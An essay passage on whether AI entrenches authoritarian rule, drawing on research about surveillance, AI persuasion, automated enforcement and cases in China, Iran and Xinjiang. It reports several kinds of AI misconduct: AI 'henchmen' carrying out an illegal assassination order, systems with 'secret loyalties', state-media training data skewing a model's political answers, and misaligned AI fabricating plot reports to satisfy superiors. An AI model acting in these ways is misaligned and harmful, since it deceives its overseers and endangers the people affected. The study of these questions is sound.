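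Like citizens, local officials distort the data. They have reason to bury alarming reports when their careers depend on calm streets, and to report threats that don't exist when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also exaggerate how well these work. Farrell doubts that machine learning can fix what is basically a political problem, and he notes that autocracies have fewer open critics to point out when a system has gone wrong. AI could help rulers bypass their officials by reading messages and payments directly, or by comparing local reports with other records, but only where officials don't control the sensors and records.

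Poor information may make an autocracy govern badly without causing it to fall. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without free elections or a free press from which to learn what people think. It has made catastrophic mistakes, including a famine that officials made worse by filing false harvest reports, and it is still in power.

### Hidden preferences and sudden crowds

Even perfect knowledge of what people think might not be enough to predict an uprising. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called hiding one's real views under social pressure "preference falsification". People who dislike the government pretend to support it, and because each sees only the others' apparent support, they all underestimate how many would join a protest. This helps explain why revolutions surprise nearly everybody, including many participants.

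In a standard example, a hundred people hate the government equally but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. The first will protest alone, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on, so all hundred end up in the street. If the second person needed two others instead, nobody would follow the first. An AI that measured everyone's anger perfectly would find almost no difference between these two societies. To tell them apart, it would have to measure how many others each person needs, which most people could not say about themselves.

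AI should be better at detecting conspiracies than at forecasting revolutions. Coup plotters have to discuss their plans with one another, and AI could detect those discussions. Many people in a revolutionary crowd have made no plan, so there is less to detect in advance.

But the government may be able to stop an uprising without predicting it. If it can arrest the first protester within minutes and keep the news from whoever would have joined next, the protest won't spread, whatever people privately believe. This requires fast detection and censorship, which are easier than prediction, and someone to make the arrest. If a crowd forms anyway, the government will have little idea how large it may become, because people will have spent years faking loyalty.

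### Censorship by language model

AI also changes what a censor can control, because a chatbot writes the answer itself, while social media platforms carry what other people write. China's rules for generative AI require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a user there may receive an approved answer with no sign that anything is missing. Others think chatbots will be hard to contain. Truex, a political scientist who studies China, cites a recent *Wall Street Journal* editorial titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism".

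There is now evidence that governments influence chatbots they don't own. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the media affects models through their training data. Their summary in Good Authority describes an audit covering 38 countries, for which they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 political questions in each country's language and in English. The less open a country's media, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than the English one.

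A small amount of text can produce such an effect in a small model. Fortune described an experiment in which researchers took Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 news items that followed Chinese state scripts. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, while the original had described it as an autocracy. Llama 2 is old and small by current standards, and a large model trained on far more text might be harder to shift. But a government that licenses its own country's chatbots can require training on much more than a few thousand news items.

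Censorship that people can bypass is still usually effective if few of them look for forbidden information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) followed people in China for 18 months after offering some of them access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead people to look for politically sensitive news, but those who were also temporarily encouraged to read it kept doing so after the encouragement ended. A censored chatbot could strengthen this kind of control, since people who get an easy answer have less reason to look elsewhere. An uncensored one could weaken it by giving users facts they would never have searched for.

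### Does persuasion produce loyalty?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful evidence on AI persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

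The AI systems were more persuasive than every group, moving opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves. Coaching from the AI that had outperformed them did not significantly improve their results. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group that had talked about something else, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

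The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This would help a propaganda ministry, which can supply any number of claims without needing them to be true.

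But the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

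These results show that AI can change what people say about a policy, and that a small part of the change can last for months after a single conversation, but not that AI can make people loyal to a government. Someone can change his mind about a tax without changing his view of who should rule, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from defending a regime when prices double or a son dies in a war. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger with no power over them. Citizens of an autocracy often know or guess that the government is behind what they hear, and some will discount it.

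But an authoritarian government has advantages that the experimenters lacked. It can talk to people every day for years and silence anyone who argues back. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, which is the most important question for this subject.

A government might also be able to prevent protest without winning people's loyalty. In Kuran's account, discontented people stay at home because they think they are alone, so it could be enough to persuade them that their neighbours are content or that protest is hopeless. This is a smaller change of mind than turning an opponent into a supporter, but it is no easier for the government to verify, because people who are afraid of the state will tell its chatbot that they agree with it whether or not they do.

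## Can AI replace the people rulers depend on?

A government that has found its opponents still needs people to arrest them, officials to carry out its decisions, and workers whose output pays for everything. Any of these people can refuse. If machines did their work, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate, which is why Amodei thinks AI could remove the limits on what autocrats can do.

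### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and the large share of dictators who fall to coups shows how often rulers fail to solve it.

The stronger the officers' forces are, the more a ruler also has to offer to keep them loyal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful coup would be worth 100 to a group of officers and they would lose 50 if it failed. If their chance of success is 30%, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so they have no reason to try. At 50% an attempt is worth 25, and at 80% it is worth 70. The ruler has to make staying loyal worth at least that much to them. The dilemma is less acute when the ruler has dangerous enemies, because officers who seize power inherit those enemies.

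Rulers have found ways to manage the problem. Some split their forces into rival services that watch one another, as North Korea does. Others hire foreigners, who have no local following. Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis, according to the political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Many rulers promote loyal people over capable ones, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. As a result, Gunitsky writes, the state governs badly and can't handle crises.

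AI seems to offer rulers subordinates that could be both capable and loyal, since a machine has no ambition to rule and no family to protect. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguish between using AI to watch human subordinates more closely and using it to replace them.

### How many people have to go along?

Suppose that an order takes *n* people to carry out, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^*n*.

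| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

If AI cut the number of people needed to carry out an order from 1,000 to ten, an order that would almost certainly have met a refusal or a leak would probably meet neither. This matters most for plans that depend on secrecy, such as a coup, because a single leak can ruin them. It matters less for controlling a crowd, where a commander can replace a reluctant policeman.

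But people don't make these decisions independently. A soldier who sees the man next to him lower his rifle is more likely to lower his own, and a whole regiment can hear the same rumour that the government is finished. Suppose instead that nine orders in ten are routine, and each person has a 0.01% chance of refusing them. The tenth is an order to fire on a crowd, which each person has a 9.9% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still about 1%, but the chance that nobody in a force of 1,000 refuses a given order is now 81%, compared with 93% for a group of ten. When ordered to fire on a crowd, about a hundred of the 1,000 refuse at once. This is closer to what happened to Ceaușescu, whose army obeyed him until it changed sides.

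Depending on fewer people therefore protects a ruler from refusals in general less than the simple calculation suggests. It mainly removes the risk of a mass refusal at the worst possible moment.

Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are. A thousand copies with the same instructions will usually make the same choice, so a force built on one model may all obey or all fail. A fault or a stolen password could affect the whole force at once.

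### Soldiers who cannot refuse

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), human security forces restrain a government in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, they may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. The paper argues that automation would weaken both restraints, even if a government automated its police only to save money.

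In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and obey the law only when this serves that person's interests. An AI henchman would avoid pointless crimes, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But fear of prison would not restrain it, and it would not betray its boss for a lighter sentence. Its owner might also be able to erase its memory, leaving investigators with less evidence.

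In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election tells an AI adviser to have her opponent killed. The adviser passes the order to a military team of AI hackers, which takes control of the opponent's self-driving bus and steers it off a bridge. Today, such an order would have to pass through officers who might refuse or report it, but in the scenario no human officer has to agree.

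O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments should use only AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders, at least in sensitive work such as policing and intelligence. This would be a valuable safeguard in a democracy whose leader wants to become a dictator, since he would need the army, police and civil service to cooperate. It would do much less in an established autocracy, where the ruler writes the laws and arresting a peaceful critic may be legal. It could even help the ruler, because an AI that strictly followed the law would also refuse to join a coup against him.

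### The last mile

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". AI gives autocrats extraordinary powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Recent cases in Russia fit this description. A pensioner in Astrakhan wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker, and the authorities identified him from surveillance footage. He received three years of restricted freedom, according to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026). In June 2026, a 15-year-old girl in the Stavropol region was sentenced to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the surname of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop. Technology can help find people like these, but somebody still has to prosecute and sentence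 them.

But neither case required much of the people who enforced the law. Officials who would refuse to fire on a crowd may be willing to process a pensioner's paperwork. If surveillance lets a government deal with its opponents one at a time, the government will less often have to give orders that people would refuse. Some punishments need hardly any enforcers, since a few people with access to the right database can freeze a bank account or cancel a travel permit.

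AI might also make human enforcers more willing to carry out orders, because a policeman who arrests whoever the computer selects may not feel that he made a choice. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, who argue that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and obscure who is accountable for them.

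There is little public evidence on how far governments have automated the use of force, partly because armies keep such things secret. Armies seem to have gone further than police. In the war in Ukraine, drones cause a large share of the casualties, and some can guide themselves over the last stretch to a target, but people still launch them and usually choose the targets. There is no well-documented case of a government putting down a protest with machines that used force without a person deciding when. Lian's objection therefore holds for today's tools, at least where a regime has to use violence on a large scale.

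Rulers would not automatically stop depending on people once powerful AI arrived. Even if AI surpassed people at mental work, a regime would need huge numbers of drones and robots to replace its soldiers and police, along with the factories, fuel and repair crews to keep them working. Killing people would probably be easier to automate than policing them. A drone can fire on a crowd, but it can't easily search a flat or take someone into custody.

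The transition would also be dangerous for the ruler, because officers who saw that machines would soon replace them would have a reason to act against the regime while they still commanded troops. But Lian's argument holds only as long as regimes need human enforcers. If a regime got through the transition with machines that could make arrests, guard buildings and repair one another, few people would be left to refuse its orders.

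### Officials who drag their feet

Officials can obstruct a government without openly defying it, by delaying a policy, leaking it to the press or carrying it out badly. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls such officials democracy's "quiet sentinels" and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out unless democracies build new legal protections.

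China's experience suggests that officials can also resist surveillance. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The central government could see what its officials were doing, but it still needed them to do their jobs, which gave them the power to object.

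Replacing officials would take away that power, and some governments say they intend to try. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026, according to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates set a two-year deadline for handing half of the federal government's work to AI agents that act on their own. These are only announcements, and a government could meet such a target by automating routine forms while leaving every important decision to people.

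Propaganda has gone further in replacing people with AI. The head of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters don't exist. She added that they need no salary and the police won't search their homes. Such presenters also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that AI administrators would appeal to rulers because they don't take bribes, build independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience, provided that the government can control them. That control may be hard to achieve. Drawing on the history of imperial China, Niu (2026) warns of "chancellorization", in which a ruler keeps his formal authority while the real capacity to govern moves to the AI systems that prepare his decisions. Niu attributes the problem to a "verification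 gap", the ruler's inability to check the work he has delegated, which may hide failures without making them rarer.

A dictator already depends on ministers to tell him what is happening, but he can check one minister's account by asking a rival. If every ministry used the same AI system, he might get the same mistake from all of them.

### When the state no longer needs workers

Citizens can also pressure a government by refusing to work or pay taxes. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power partly because unrest threatened their safety and disrupted industry. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced AI and robots could end elites' dependence on other people's work. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, but the owner of enough robots would need almost nobody, and so would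 have little material reason to pay for other people's schools, hospitals or pensions.

Dependence on workers has also changed autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues note that autocratic governments had to invest in education, and they consider this a substantial reason why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations later. An autocracy that could grow rich without educated workers would not have to risk democratization by educating its people.

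Something like this already happens in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and rely less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that people in these countries participate less in politics, while the government can spend its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could have a similar effect if most tax revenue came from the profits of automated companies.

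Even oil states depend on some workers. Iran's oil workers were a small part of its workforce, but their strikes in late 1978 cut off most of the country's oil exports, and the Shah fled in January 1979. Workers' leverage depends less on their number than on how hard they are to replace, so a ruler who had automated 95% of the economy's work could still be vulnerable to a strike by the people who did the other 5%.

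Labour has not lost its value yet. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning a very bad outcome that is probably unlikely. He concentrates on the United States and leaves China to specialists, so applying his argument to an existing autocracy goes further than he does.

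If powerful AI made most workers replaceable, strikes would lose much of their force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who seized power could respond to strikes and civil disobedience by using AI workers. Citizens wouldn't necessarily become poor, since a rich government might pay them generously to keep them quiet, as the Gulf monarchies do. But they would depend on the government's payments, and would have little to threaten it with if it stopped paying.

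Carvalho also points out that robots could shrink the government's tax base. Suppose a rich family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and look after its house. The family no longer buys much or employs anyone, so there is little left to tax. An autocrat could seize the factory, but only if he were stronger than the robots' owners.

### The new palace guard

Someone has to build, run and repair a ruler's AI systems, and the people who do this gain power over the ruler. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Engineers who maintain a surveillance system can influence which threats it flags and what the ruler sees, and the ruler probably lacks the skill to check their work.

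The engineers who run a ruler's warning systems could bring him down without fighting anyone. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a more automated state, warnings would come through software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts for a few hours, leaving the ruler unaware of the threat.

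Relying on fewer people also makes it easier to conspire against the ruler. If ten people can run a security system, it may take only ten to turn it against him, and under the simple assumptions above they have a 90% chance of avoiding a leak. It is much cheaper for the ruler to make ten people rich than 100,000 soldiers, but he may not know which ten he needs. After many IT specialists left Russia in 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers as a group deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. In Gunitsky's view, a regime has to hold on to all its engineers because it can't tell in advance which ones will matter.

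Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves and would have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the giant data centre at the centre of the UAE's plans. In June 2026, the American government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone, including any police force that relied on them, until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

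A foreign supplier may be less likely than local officers to support a palace coup, as Gunitsky notes, but it answers to its own government. A regime could avoid depending on a foreign supplier by running an openly available model on its own computers. Global Voices points out that Chinese developers publish models that anyone can modify. A foreign supplier could not shut such a model off, but the regime would still need chips and its own engineers.

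Powerful AI could do much of the engineers' work, although Gunitsky doubts that AI systems will run themselves in the foreseeable future. Even if AI did this work, whoever trained it might have tampered with it. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve the law or the public while secretly advancing a small group's interests. Because developers could build a whole AI workforce from a few systems, tampering with those few might compromise all of it. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. Outsiders might achieve something similar by hacking a system after its owners deploy it.

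A ruler could protect himself by using several systems from rival teams and having each check the others, as dictators have long done with their security services. This would make a takeover harder, but he would need more engineers, which would bring back some of the dependence on people he was trying to avoid.

Control of AI therefore creates a new way to stage a coup while ruling out some old ones. This might make a particular regime less secure without making its people any freer, because whoever took over would inherit the same surveillance and machines. Forethought adds that the new rulers could eventually replace even their loyal supporters with AI. Officials who understood this would have a reason not to help. A ruler could promise to keep them on, but nobody could hold him to it once he no longer needed them.

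### Would the machines obey?

AI may not do what its owner wants, and engineers do not yet know how to guarantee it will. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that the methods developers use to make AI follow instructions often fail in current models and may work less well on systems smarter than people.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current AI systems already behave in ways their developers don't intend. It attributes this mainly to training that rewards the wrong behaviour on tasks whose results are hard to check, not to coherent goals of the systems' own or deliberate sabotage. Much of a secret police force's work is hard to check. If it arrests ten people and no uprising follows, nobody can easily tell whether it stopped a plot or imprisoned innocent people. An AI trained to write reports that satisfied its superiors might learn to write convincing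 reports of plots that didn't exist.

This makes today's AI systems unreliable, but not rivals for power. A dictator can tolerate some unreliability, since his human subordinates also lie to him. Powerful AI that controlled his weapons and communications would be a bigger risk. If he couldn't be sure it would obey him, he would face the guardianship dilemma again, with the AI as the guard. His subjects might not benefit from its disobedience either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which an AI-run state pursues its own survival and treats people as threats or inconveniences.

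A ruler who took this danger seriously might keep a large human force as a check on the machines. He would then still depend on people who could refuse his orders.

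## What has happened where authoritarian governments use AI?

Chinese police have been buying facial recognition on a large scale since the early 2010s, and the government has published many of the contracts. That makes China the best place to test the arguments about prevention and enforcement against what has happened.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt so far to measure whether AI reduces unrest. It uses 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a new policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott.

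The economists then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of them, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This is early evidence that AI was taking over some police work, though people still had to act on what the software found.

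These purchases make the effect of AI hard to measure. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather, which affects whether people gather and which the police can't choose. They used 18 weather measurements, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then checked whether the same favourable conditions produced less unrest where police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

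unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × conditions + *c* × (AI × conditions) + controls

Conditions favourable to unrest had less effect where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, conditions one standard deviation more favourable raised unrest by an estimated 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, they raised it by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect was reduced by more than half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

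The economists also considered other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have less unrest. A history of unrest did not explain the pattern either.

The result is still less solid than the headline number suggests. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, though it meets the usual 5% standard once the economists allow for population. Although nobody controlled the weather, the police chose where to put the AI, and they may have done other things in the same places, such as recruiting informants. GDELT also relies on news reports, so if the police forces with the most AI were also the best at keeping incidents out of the news, a drop in reporting would look like a drop in unrest. Beraja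 and colleagues reply that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the pattern is similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident.

The one-quarter reduction is in how strongly unrest responds to conditions that favour it, not in unrest overall. Under average conditions, a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is practically nothing. That number isn't a reliable estimate of the overall effect, because troubled places buy more AI. The economists do have decent evidence that facial recognition makes surges of unrest smaller.

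They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Most local unrest is about a particular grievance and would not bring down the Communist Party even if it went unchecked. Protests brought down about a quarter of the authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. If AI also prevented a quarter of successful national uprisings, which is a generous assumption, the breakdown rate would fall by about 6%, from 4% a year to just under 3.8%. The true benefit to a regime could be larger, since protests also push insiders to act and force rulers into elections, but the effect would have to be far stronger to entrench a regime.

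### How police contracts helped the AI industry

Beraja and colleagues found that repression helped this industry, although economists have often considered innovation a weakness of autocracies because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. Companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting.

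A plausible reason is that the police gave these companies money and huge collections of faces to train on, both of which the companies could also use for other products. Companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same restive places improved less. Companies without contracts showed no sign of losing out.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist who did not work on the study, called the result a "positive feedback loop" (Dizikes 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). The government buys AI to control unrest, the purchases improve the AI, and the better AI helps the government control unrest.

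It is unclear how far this loop extends beyond facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues counted new products, most of them modest improvements, and could not tell whether police demand drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. Language models learn mainly from text, which censorship and fear can make less useful, while fear does not make images of people's faces less useful for training facial recognition. Still, the finding gives less reason to hope that repression alone will keep autocracies behind in AI.

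### Do regimes with more surveillance last longer?

In *The Digital Dictators*, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright compared authoritarian regimes that fell after 2000 with those that survived. On average, the survivors had used more digital repression, such as online censorship, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. Regimes that used more of it also faced fewer protests. But the statistical link with survival is small and could be due to chance, because the data cover so few years. Regimes that used more digital repression also tended to use more violence against their opponents, so it is hard to know which kind of repression helped them.

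A bigger problem is that strong regimes can afford more surveillance. In an invented example, 50 stable autocracies each have a 2% chance of falling every year, and 50 shaky ones each have an 8% chance. Forty of the stable regimes and ten of the shaky ones buy a surveillance system that has no effect. The buyers would then fall at an average rate of 3.2% a year and the others at 6.8%, so the useless system would appear to cut the risk by more than half.

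Comparing countries can also understate how much surveillance helps. If governments buy it when they are frightened, as Chinese police do, the buyers will be in more danger than they look, so a system that works may seem useless. Because wealth and fear both affect what governments buy, we can't tell from a raw comparison how much the technology helps.

Comparing places within one country avoids some of this. Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Once they had the systems, county governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that surveillance lets rulers find and arrest their opponents, so they no longer need to spend as much on keeping the whole population reasonably content.

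Those systems were older and cruder than today's AI. Still, Xu's result suggests that surveillance can make life worse for people who would never have protested, even if it doesn't help the regime last longer.

### Protest in a heavily watched country

All this technology has not stopped people in China from protesting. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, counted 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent there in 2025, 44% more than in 2024 (*China Dissent Monitor*, 2026). In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) at the Peace Research Institute Oslo called China's population the "world's most digitally surveilled" and cited the rising count as a reason to doubt that AI has given Beijing the control many people feared.

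The count depends heavily on what researchers can see. They gather reports from the news, civil society groups and Chinese social media, where a machine-learning program helps them find posts about protests. Kevin Slaten, the project's research lead, said in Freedom House's *Q&A* that some posts disappear within minutes. He added that little of the dissent among activists and ethnic and religious minorities appears on Chinese social media, because the security services watch these groups especially closely. When the team checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, two-thirds were gone. The project went offline for part of 2025 after the American government cut foreign funding.

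Freedom House's count of dissent events in China had been rising, but it fell in 2026. On 12 February, China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". From April to June, Freedom House recorded 846 events, 45% fewer than a year earlier. It thinks censorship probably explains much of the fall, since it estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin halved. Carrozza and colleagues wrote that dissent was still rising in mid-June, before the new figures came out in July. Slaten is one of their co-authors, so their assessment is not independent of the count.

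So neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of how well AI prevents protest. A slowing economy left many companies unable to pay their workers, and labour protests rose by 58% in 2025. AI could have prevented some protests that year while unpaid wages caused many more, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the cameras.

The Chinese government may also care less about the number of protests than about whether they spread. According to Slaten, people often don't know how common protests are even in their own city, so a protest can look abnormal to those living nearby. If censorship keeps people from finding out, the government may be able to tolerate thousands of small protests a year.

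Some protests still grow very quickly. In August 2025, a video of students bullying a teenage girl spread online in Jiangyou, in Sichuan province. Hundreds of people went to the government building to complain about how the authorities had handled the bullying, and the police cracked down on them. That evening thousands came out, and some chanted "give us back democracy". Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests since 2024 that began with harm to a person or, in one case, to animals. Protests that grow this quickly fit Kuran's account of why uprisings surprise almost everyone. But the police ended the Jiangyou protest, and it did not become a national movement.

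Surveillance has not replaced physical repression. Freedom House found some form of repression in at least a quarter of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13% in 2023.

Carrozza and colleagues suggest that surveillance and censorship might even cause protest in the long run by destroying people's trust in the government. That is possible, but trust could fall for many reasons, and a government can survive for a long time with little of it.

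### Health codes and blank paper

In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and some customers planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. During the pandemic, every Chinese citizen needed a phone app that showed a green, yellow or red health code, and anyone with a red code could not travel freely. Local officials turned the customers' codes red. An official investigation later found that they had done this to more than 1,300 people, and the authorities punished five officials.

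A few people with access to a database had stopped journeys that police would otherwise have had to block at stations and on roads, but this worked only briefly. In July, a crowd of depositors still reached Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat them. Soon afterwards, the authorities began repaying some of the money. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's view, the lasting damage was that people had seen officials use a health system for political ends.

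In October 2022, Peng Lifa hung banners criticising Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing. In late November, a fire killed at least ten people in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese people blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds gathered in Ürümqi and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for, and some called for Xi to step down. China's surveillance system did not prevent these protests. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its pandemic controls.

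Surveillance failed to prevent the protests, which Anastasopoulos and Lian treat as a failure of AI-based control. It was more useful to the police afterwards, and protesters reported that officers had traced them through their phones. Peng received a nine-year prison sentence in July 2025, according to CIVICUS Monitor. Nothing on the scale of the White Paper protests seems to have followed.

The regime also survived partly because it gave way and ended the controls, though it had other reasons to do so, including their cost and the spread of a variant they could no longer contain. But a government that can drop a hated policy and then quietly find the people who protested against it is more likely to survive than one that can do only one of these.

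### What saved the government in Iran

After protests against Iran's compulsory hijab rules began in 2022, the government installed AI-assisted street cameras to identify women who broke the rules. Many women kept going out with their hair uncovered. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these protests the largest since the 1979 revolution.

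The government survived because its forces, with help from foreign militias, killed people with live ammunition. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though estimates vary widely.

Cameras that look for uncovered hair are a weak test of whether AI can stop people organising. But this uprising does show that a government can fail to prevent an uprising and still survive if enough armed people obey it. Bangladesh's government had also spent heavily on intercepting phones and monitoring the internet. It fell in August 2024, after the army refused to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew against student-led protests. The two countries differ in many ways, but in both the outcome depended on what armed men were willing to do, and no surveillance system decided it. This supports Lian's argument that surveillance alone does not enforce a government's orders.

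There is a danger of learning too much from cases like these, since they come to our attention only because prevention failed.

### Who controlled Xinjiang?

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is the strongest case for the claim that technology can give a government control over a whole population. Carrozza and colleagues describe a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, on a scale "previously unimaginable". From 2017, the authorities also detained perhaps a million people or more in camps. The region had seen riots and deadly attacks in the years before, and the Chinese government says there have been no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016.

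The *China Cables*, a set of leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, give some idea of how software and officers worked together. According to one bulletin, the police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officers sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The software compiled the list far faster than investigators could have, but officers still had to find the people on it, and about a third were not detained that week.

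The software was not very sophisticated. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform. The app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or avoided their own front door. At least some of its logic used simple rules, such as flagging a driver who was not the registered owner of the car. A government could have written rules like these decades ago, although it would have struggled to collect the data.

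Surveillance in Xinjiang required a great many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertisements for police and security jobs there in the year after August 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay regularly with local families, most of them Uyghur. Xinjiang has nearly 12 million Uyghurs, so there was roughly one visiting official for every dozen, a ratio within the range of estimates for informants in East Germany.

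We can't say precisely how much of the control came from technology, because the government introduced the cameras, camps, checkpoints and home visits together. Stalin's police imprisoned and killed more people using paper files, so the camps did not need AI. But without phone scans, checkpoints and databases, the government would have found it much harder to follow people outside the camps.

In November 2022, people in Ürümqi marched against the lockdown, even though the city was among the most heavily watched in the world. Most of the protesters were apparently from China's Han majority. They lived among the same cameras as their Uyghur neighbours, but the state had not sent their relatives to camps in large numbers. This suggests that fear of what officials would do deterred people from protesting more than the cameras did.

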